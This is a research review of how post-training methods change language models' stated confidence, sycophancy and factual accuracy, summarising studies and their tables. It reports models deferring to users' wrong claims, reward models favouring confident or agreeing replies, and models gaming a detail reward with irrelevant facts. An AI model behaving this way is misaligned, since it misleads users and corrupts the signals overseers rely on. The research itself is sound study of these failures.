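In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used about 3,000 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a dataset for testing reward models. It labels the better reply in each pair "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Before each prompt, they added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They then added a random confidence score to the end of each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

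| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B reward model | Tülu 2 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected reply beats chosen, no scores attached | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| Rejected reply beats chosen, high score on rejected and low on chosen | 59% | 52% | 36% |
| High score beats low, same chosen reply | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| High score beats low, same rejected reply | 87% | 94% | 59% |

When two bad replies differed only in their confidence score, both dedicated reward models nearly always gave more reward to the one with the high score (last row). This bias was much weaker in Tülu 2, a chat model whose probabilities imply a reward because it was trained with DPO. The third row alone would not be a problem, because a high score on a good reply deserves a higher reward.

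A reply labeled "rejected" in RewardBench isn't always false, and reward models are seldom trained on replies that end in a confidence score. The bias can also directly affect a language model's stated confidence only if the model's replies during training include its confidence.

### Two ways to change the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which needs to know the right answers. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model before reinforcement learning begins:

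1. Take pairs of replies that clearly differ in quality, and make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each reply.
2. Train the existing reward model further, so that high confidence wins on the chosen reply and low confidence wins on the rejected one.
3. Use the corrected reward model in ordinary PPO.

After the second step, the Llama reward model favoured high confidence on 38% of the rejected replies, down from 94%. It still picked the chosen reply in 82% of the original pairs, compared with 83% before.

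The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. When a reply contains a stated confidence, a program removes it and has the reward model score the rest. It then compares this score with a running average, which moves a tenth of the way towards the mean score of each new batch. With confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

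which simplifies to

reward = average + 2 × confidence × (score − average)

Stating confidence is therefore like betting that the reply will score above average, with more confidence meaning a larger stake. Suppose the average score is 1. At zero confidence, a reply that scores 2 and a reply that scores 0 both earn 1. At full confidence, the first earns 3 and the second earns −1.

PPO-C has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Its reward is linear in stated confidence, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating full confidence when its expected score is even slightly above average, and no confidence otherwise. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and it gives the model no incentive to say "70%" when the chance of being right is 70%. Applying a proper scoring rule would require knowing which answers are right.

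Leng's team trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with both remedies and tested them on six sets of questions covering mathematics, science, common sense, professional knowledge, counting and popular misconceptions. The models answered each set directly and after writing out their reasoning. The table averages the twelve results for each model.

| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: accuracy | Llama: AUROC | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: AUROC |
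|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.387 | 54.9% | 0.560 | 0.369 | 58.5% | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.355 | 59.2% | 0.562 | 0.369 | 59.5% | 0.548 |
| PPO with prompts asking for confidence | 0.403 | 58.8% | 0.522 | 0.373 | 59.6% | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 60.2% | 0.564 | 0.299 | 59.6% | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.558 | 0.324 | 59.7% | 0.568 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but on average PPO lowered Llama's ECE and left Mistral's unchanged. The third row is better evidence for their explanation. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies. Llama's ECE rose to 0.403, and on some tests its AUROC was almost exactly 0.5, as it would be if the model stated the same confidence every time. The same change hardly affected Mistral.

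Both remedies reduced ECE without lowering average accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, both scored within 0.13 points of ordinary PPO, so training these models to be more helpful did not require making them overconfident. But AUROC barely changed and stayed close to 0.5. The remedies mostly lowered the models' stated confidence, which remained nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

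A version for DPO did better on this point. Leng's team continued training a Mistral model that had already been through DPO, adding the comparisons between high and low confidence to the DPO loss. Average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224 and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same replies lowered ECE to 0.283 but raised AUROC only to 0.575. Over half of the improvement in ECE therefore came from the extra preference training, while most of the improvement in AUROC required the confidence comparisons.

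### Annotators and hedged answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, with no answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, assured ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. This bias against hedging may start with people, because reward models learn from people's choices.

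The preference data behind that reward model showed a similar but weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The annotators apparently marked down doubt but didn't favour certainty. This is compatible with the RewardBench results, because a comparison of high with low confidence can't show whether the first was rewarded or the second penalised.

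Differences of half a percentage point are small, and annotators may have had good reason to reject some of the hedged texts. When Zhou's team prompted nine chat models to express their certainty, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the confident ones. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides stronger evidence because it deliberately varied how assertive the texts were. Annotators preferred the more assertive texts, and assertiveness influenced how they judged errors.

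In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but there was no measurement of Llama 2 after SFT alone.

A model that leaves out hedges can mislead people even if it never claims to be certain. In a trivia game, participants relied on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt about 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones, but on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. Misplaced confidence also had a lasting effect. Zhou and colleagues had a fictional assistant give five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then express its confidence correctly for 30 more. Participants made the right choice in 86% of those later rounds, compared with 98% when the assistant had instead hedged five correct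 answers early on.

### Agreeing with the user

Judges may also reward answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When they challenged Claude 1.3 with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

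The researchers had GPT-4 rate 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply human judges preferred from those features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although the judges also favoured truthful replies. Each feature changed the chance that a reply was preferred by at most about 6%. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data, so harmlessness training doesn't explain the incentive to agree with users.

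They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored persuasive replies that agreed with the user higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing replies scored higher 45% of the time. The team made the test deliberately tough by using a similar reward model to select each agreeing reply from 4,096 samples. The 95% figure probably partly reflects a preference for fuller replies, since corrections did much better when they included an explanation.

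A reward model that sometimes favours sycophancy doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds became more common, but sycophancy was already present when that training began.

More recent measurements at each training stage help explain this. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and how much a suggestion reduces it. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2 points, a model that started with a lead of 1 adopts the suggested answer and a model that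 started with a lead of 4 doesn't, though both respond equally strongly.

Post-training made the typical lead of a model's preferred answer two to twenty times as large, while accuracy usually changed little. Tuned models therefore adopted a wrong answer suggested in the question less often than their base models did, even though they gave the suggestion no less weight. Overconfidence can look like resistance to sycophancy, but it also makes a model's wrong answers harder to correct. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's.

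In conversation, the tuned models deferred to the user much more. When the user included a wrong answer in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", the models adopted it on 12–52% of questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user suggested it after the model had answered, they adopted it on 61–100%. The base models that could be tested largely kept their answers when the user merely objected, but every tuned model deferred more often than its base model.

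This tendency was already present after SFT, so preference training can't be its only source. Its later course depended on the training recipe. In Tülu 3 it was strongest after SFT and DPO reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew with every stage. In the conversations, Yao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the models answered with a single letter without reasoning first.

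### Warmer models make more factual errors

If SFT alone can make a model defer to users, training on tone may affect accuracy even without a reward model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), using five chat models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote the replies in a warmer tone while keeping their meaning and facts. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations for two epochs and compared it with the original chat model. The rewriting instructions called for reassurance, closeness and validation of the user's feelings, so the training covered more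 than friendly wording and included behavior close to agreeing with the user.

The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, which is large given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The increases of 10 to 30 points mentioned in the abstract must describe particular models or conditions rather than the average.

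The difference between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference or admiration towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Sadness and false beliefs mattered most, which could be because warm models tend to comfort people by agreeing with them. That wouldn't explain why warm models also made more errors when the user expressed neither sadness nor a false belief.

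Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the extra errors. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Abstentions don't explain the errors either, because the team excluded replies that declined to answer, except on disinformation, where declining counted as correct. Scores on MMLU and grade-school mathematics, which measure general ability, stayed about the same, apart from an 8.6-point drop on MMLU for the smallest Llama model.

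The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so their extra errors did not come from becoming more harmless or from a general breakdown in their safeguards. Other forms of warmth training may change refusal rates more. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports weaker safety after empathetic fine-tuning, along with modest declines on MMLU in all the models it tested.

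### Cold and neutral controls

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the warm models should be compared with models trained on the same conversations in a different tone. Ibrahim's team trained "cold" versions of Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

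The training settings were identical for Qwen and Llama, so the difference between warm and cold must come from how the replies were written. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker because the cold model became unstable at the warm model's learning rate and the team had to use a lower one. The results also show that a change of style can cause errors even without a reward model that rewards them, since none of these runs used one.

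The cold control can't show how much of the damage relative to the *original* model comes from warmth, because practice in giving direct answers may improve accuracy and offset losses from fine-tuning. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore added a neutral control trained on ChatGPT's unedited replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, nearly ten times as many as Ibrahim's team. The table shows average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and medical exam questions.

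| Model | Original | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Most of the drop in scores occurred even when the models were trained on replies whose tone had not been changed. Training on warm replies lowered Llama's score by another 1.7 points and Qwen's by another 0.7, while DeepSeek scored higher with warm replies than with unchanged ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the short factual questions used in the tests.

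This weakens the case that warmth caused most of the losses in the *Nature* study, but it isn't a failed replication. Shi's team used much more data, and only one of their three models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also in Ibrahim's study. Their TruthfulQA and medical questions were multiple-choice, while Ibrahim's models answered in their own words. The scores in the table also come from questions without the sad remarks and false beliefs that widened the gap in Ibrahim's study. And if fine-tuning on these conversations fully explained the losses, the cold models should have gotten worse too.

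Prompting a model to be warm leaves its weights unchanged, so fine-tuning can't be responsible for the prompt's effect on accuracy. Ibrahim's team found that an instruction to be warm could also reduce accuracy, though less consistently than training did. In Shi's experiments, such an instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%, while an instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts produced the best TriviaQA score of all the prompts tested. The effect varied by model and task, however, and the general instruction to be warm raised Llama's score on grade-school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%.

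Shi's team also fine-tuned the three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. When all the replies were warm, Llama's scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA didn't change. But all three models' honesty scores fell on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without pressure. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen's from 0.31 to 0.22, and DeepSeek's from 0.68 to 0.55. MASK had only 125 questions, so the smaller drops are uncertain.

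When the researchers matched tone to task, using warm replies for emotional support and firm ones for users' false claims, the models scored 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 on MASK. All three scores are higher than with uniform warmth, so at least part of the loss in honesty comes from using warmth everywhere and can be avoided. Llama and DeepSeek still scored below their original versions.

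## Biographies and other long answers

Most of the accuracy tests described so far asked for a single fact, which a grader can mark right or wrong. A biography can contain dozens of facts, and post-training often changes both how many a model includes and how many of them are true. This makes it harder to say whether training has made long answers better or worse.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

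Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into "atomic facts", statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician who died in 1852" contains three. Annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia, and a model's score is the average share of supported facts per answer. Scoring whole sentences would be too crude, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so later studies mostly use an automatic version in which language models do the splitting and checking.

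The score measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. It doesn't measure recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, and it ignores answers in which the model abstains. Two answers to the same question show why this matters:

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9 | 24 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| F1, target of 9 true claims | 0.95 | 0.89 |
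| F1, target of 20 true claims | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The short answer has higher precision and fewer errors, but the long one contains far more information. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall here is the number of true claims divided by a target number, capped at 1, so which answer scores higher depends on the target. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, sets the target at about 20.

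The long answer adds 15 true claims and 5 false ones. Someone reading about a composer may accept the extra errors to get the extra facts, but someone looking up drug doses probably won't.

Writing longer biographies can also lower a model's precision, even if its knowledge stays the same. In every model that Min and colleagues tested, claims later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones. Early facts, such as nationality and profession, tend to appear more often in the training text, and later claims may build on earlier mistakes.

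### Llama 2 before and after SFT and DPO

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed Llama 2 70B through a standard training recipe. They fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from OpenAssistant, along with examples of how to rate answers. They then applied DPO to about 18,000 pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model had written and rated itself. The table shows the results for biographies, with the average number of facts in each. The last column shows how often, on general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the standard SFT and DPO model.

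| Model | FActScore | True facts | False facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, shown five example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | not tested |
| After SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| After SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| FLAME, the modified recipe | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own version | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 66.2% |

False facts rose to 2.6 times their original number, but true facts also rose. SFT added 5.8 true and 13.3 false facts per biography, and DPO added another 3.5 true and 8.2 false, so about 30% of the net additions at each stage were true. The additional errors don't look like a loss of knowledge, because the trained models wrote more facts of both kinds.

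The base model's five example biographies also showed it how much to write, so part of the drop after SFT may come from removing them. The SFT and DPO models received the same plain request, so missing examples can't explain the drop after DPO. DPO made biographies 22% longer and answers to general instructions 64% longer. The model had rated answers for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, criteria that tend to favour detail. Harmlessness was not among them, so a reward for harmlessness can't explain the extra errors.

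DPO clearly made the biographies less accurate, but its effect on two other sets of factual questions was less clear. On Alpaca Fact, the FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. On FAVA, it fell from 54.4 to 52.9, although the average answer gained 6.9 true claims and only 1.0 false one. When the claims from all FAVA answers are pooled, the share that are true rises from 45% to 51%. The two results differ because FActScore gives every answer equal weight, whether it contains three claims or fifty.

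Llama 2 Chat made the most false claims and also had the highest win rate. Meta trained the model on its own data, including preferences about safety, so we can't tell from these results which part of the training was responsible.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

SFT on human-written answers can increase a model's errors even if everything in the answers is true. The writer may have known or looked up facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Training on the answers makes the model more likely to state those facts, but it may also teach the model to give similar details about other people even when it lacks the knowledge to get them right.

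Lin and colleagues tested this explanation with the smaller Llama 2 7B, using only biographies. The base model wrote one set of training biographies unaided and a second set with relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The second set was much more accurate, scoring 55.4 against 39.1. But SFT on the second set produced a less accurate model than SFT on the first, scoring 35.7 against 37.9.

The difference was much larger with DPO. When the researchers trained the model to prefer the Wikipedia-based biographies to its unaided ones, its score fell to 23.5. False facts per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9 and true facts fell from 13.5 to 12.7, so greater length can't fully explain the drop. When they instead trained the model to prefer the more accurate of two biographies it had written unaided, it scored 41.6.

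Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effect of fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, using short questions, where answer length plays no part. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

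The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell, roughly in line with this formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

Most of the damage came late in training. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the most familiar test questions correctly when the researchers stopped training at its best overall performance, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. After 50 epochs, it answered only 55.8% correctly. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the loss. But these remedies may not work for long answers. Lin and colleagues trained for about three epochs on their SFT data, so heavy overtraining probably doesn't explain their result.

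Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, partly because accuracy also fell on kinds of question missing from the training data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught models invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the models were simply learning to guess, both kinds of name should do similar damage. But after 10,000 new facts, accuracy on facts the model already knew had dropped by 10.3 percentage points with realistic names and by only 2.1 with identifiers. After a million, the drop was 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with identifiers.

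Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. The model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan. This interference can explain why a model loses facts, but it less easily explains FLAME's longer biographies, which contained more true facts as well as more false ones.

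The same team showed that most of the forgetting can be avoided. They trained a model briefly on familiar facts, froze a copy, and continued training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. In their main experiment, this cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, standard SFT lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while the penalized version reached 85.2%. A judge also rated the penalized version's replies slightly better.

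Another way to change SFT is to reduce the model's confidence in doubtful parts of the training answers. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) penalizes the model for giving high probability to poorly supported facts. The penalty improved average results on factual tests, but its strength had to be balanced against general ability.

### FLAME's separate treatment of factual questions

The modified recipe in *FLAME* treats questions that need factual answers differently from requests such as "tell me a story". It has three steps:

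1. Ask a fine-tuned model which instructions need factual knowledge. It selected 1,013 of the 3,200.
2. For those instructions, replace the human answers in SFT with answers from the base model. Keep the human answers for everything else.
3. In DPO, add about 4,200 pairs in which the preferred answer has a higher share of supported claims. Leave out pairs whose answers differ greatly in how well they follow the instruction.

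FLAME raised the biography score by 5.6 points over the standard recipe, with 6.5 fewer false facts and 1.3 more true ones per biography. On average, then, the gain didn't require less detail, although in one example the model wrote less about an obscure person. Changing only the SFT stage produced 4.0 of the 5.6 points. FLAME also scored higher on Alpaca Fact and FAVA.

FLAME recovered only about half of the drop in score from the base model, and its biographies still contained twice as many false claims as the base model's. The automatic fact-checker used to choose the preferred answers may have limited the improvement. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ranking.

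FLAME's reported win rate of 51.2% suggested that it improved accuracy without making answers less helpful. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70-billion-parameter models, they got a higher biography score than the original, 54.2, but a win rate of only 37.7%. They had to use different reward models and a different judge, so the original win rate may still be right for its own setup. For now, though, the evidence that FLAME makes answers more factual is better than the evidence that it keeps them as helpful.

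### Changing which answer training prefers

Before FLAME, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO for accuracy alone in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people, scored them, and trained on every pair with different scores, preferring the higher-scoring biography. One version, FS, scored biographies by checking their claims against Wikipedia. The other, MC, needed no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a base model, and used the share that agreed with one another as the score.

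| Llama 2 7B | True facts | False facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores (FS) | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% |
| DPO with confidence scores (MC) | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% |

FS made biographies more detailed and cut errors by more than half, while MC cut errors but also removed a little detail. MC's success is relevant to calibration because it means a base model's confidence contains enough information about the truth to train a more accurate model. Human fact-checkers confirmed the gain from FS on the older Llama 1, where accuracy rose from 58% to 85%.

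The training and test prompts were of the same kind, however, and the team didn't measure general helpfulness. In a small sample, GPT-4 judged the FS version of Llama 2 less conversational than the SFT version in about two thirds of cases. When Lin and colleagues tried a similar accuracy-only DPO on their general assistant, the resulting model's win rate against the standard model was 40.8%. Llama 2 Chat had higher precision here than the SFT model, the reverse of the pattern in *FLAME*, so the direction of the effect depends on which SFT model one compares it with.

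Ordinary preference data can do harm more directly when the preferred answer is the false one, perhaps because it sounds more fluent or confident. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct such pairs with a method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated, and a program swaps the two if the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. Pairs with one answer of each kind also get a stronger push:

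loss = −ln σ(β × (m − λ))

Here m is the margin from the ordinary DPO loss, and λ is 100 in the main experiments. The other pairs use ordinary DPO.

The researchers tested seven chat models on held-out prompts and counted an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini rated its factuality below 5 out of 10. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two, leaving the average at 22%. F-DPO reduced the average to 12% and did better than standard DPO in every model, although Gemma 2 2B still did slightly worse than it had before either kind of training.

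| Hallucination rate | Starting model | Standard DPO | Standard DPO with swapped pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

In these three models, swapping the misordered pairs either undid nearly all the damage from DPO or more than made up for it. This is good evidence that the harm came from the choice of preferred answers, not from DPO itself.

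The size of F-DPO's improvement is less certain. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, and the paper doesn't report answer length or the number of true and false claims. The factuality score also partly measured refusal. In one example, the judge gave 1 out of 10 to a reply that went along with a request to break into encrypted communications, and 9 to one that declined, mainly on legal and ethical grounds. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy could therefore be a gain in harmlessness.

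The changes on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, were small and mixed. Qwen2 7B's rate fell from 2.0% to 1.4%, while Qwen3 8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA offers better evidence, because length and refusals don't affect it. Qwen2.5 14B scored 50.0% on it at the start, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

F-DPO may also affect confidence. With β at 0.1 and λ at 100, its loss keeps widening the margin between the two answers well after the standard DPO loss has almost stopped doing so, and Huang and colleagues blamed such widening for confident errors. Chaduvula's team didn't measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors became more confident.

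### Reinforcement learning with a reward for detail

Reinforcement learning generates and scores new answers throughout training, which gives a model more chances to exploit a weakness in how answers are scored. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding precision alone led to much shorter answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Also rewarding the number of true facts led to irrelevant ones. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

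Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × J

F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the first part is 9/11, or 0.82, for the short answer and 24/31, or 0.77, for the long one. The second part favours the long answer. If the judge rates them equally, the long answer scores higher overall when λ is above about 0.05. Developers who use this formula have to decide how much an extra true fact is worth.

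Across six sets of questions, the trained model's precision was 23.1 percentage points higher on average than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23% more true facts. Shorter answers can't explain the gain in precision, since the number of true facts rose. The judge preferred the trained model's answers more than half the time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles length differently. It combines a factual checklist with an explicit penalty for long answers and a separate reward for general quality.

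Amatya and colleagues reran the method of Chen and colleagues with a tenth of the published training. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of true facts fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This is weak evidence about the full training run, but it shows that the gains don't come quickly. Even with the reward for relevance switched on, 36% of the biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request.

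The same team applied this method, FLAME and three others to one chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared them on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. Only two results, both on long answers, were significantly better than the original chat model's. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source, the target number of facts or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did.

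## Safety tuning and factual accuracy

Comparing a released chat model with its base model can't show what the safety data did, because the two also differ in chat format, instruction data and preference data. Comparing two finished versions of the same model has a similar weakness. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench about twice as often as the ordinary chat version. It does not attribute the difference to reasoning, because the two versions were also trained on different data.

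Researchers can test the effect of safety data by retraining a model without it or by adding it to a finished model. Retraining separates the effect better because both versions otherwise go through the same training. Adding the data afterwards takes less compute, but it mixes the effect of the safety examples with the effect of any further training.

### Leaving the safety data out

Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage of their 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 without the safety datasets and gave both versions the same tests. The averages in the table are calculated from their scores.

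| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Average of all eleven tests except safety | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |

The safety data raised the safety score by 18.4 points and lowered the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, by 0.2. That drop means very little, since leaving out the mathematics data also changed the PopQA score by 0.2. The largest apparent drop was 1.1 points, in competition mathematics, and the TruthfulQA score was slightly better with the safety data.

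This is the most direct evidence on whether safety data makes a model forget facts, but it comes from one training run of each version, at one model size and one stage of training. The version without safety data still scored 74.7 on safety, probably because GPT-4o, which refuses some harmful requests, wrote many of the remaining example answers. The experiment therefore compares more harmlessness training with less, not with none. The safety data from Lambert's team also included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to teach the model not to refuse them. Safety data without such requests might harm factual accuracy more.

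*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the Tülu 3 data and the same base model, and extended it to DPO. Removing the safety data lowered the average safety score from 88.2 to 49.6 after SFT and from 80.1 to 48.4 after DPO. The average score for general abilities also fell, from 67.4 to 59.5 after SFT and from 64.3 to 59.1 after DPO.

They call these losses of ability modest, but 7.9 points is far more than the 0.6 in the original experiment. The averages don't show which abilities account for the difference, and the filter may have removed examples that taught more than safety. Still, if safety data greatly reduced general ability, removing it should have raised the scores.

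### Adding refusals to a finished reasoning model

Accuracy fell much more when researchers added safety training at the end. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length before answering. They trained each model for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. One of the two datasets paired every request with the same short thought and a flat refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning before the reply. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

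| Model | GPQA: original | GPQA: short refusals | GPQA: long reasoning | Harmful: original | Harmful: short refusals | Harmful: long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

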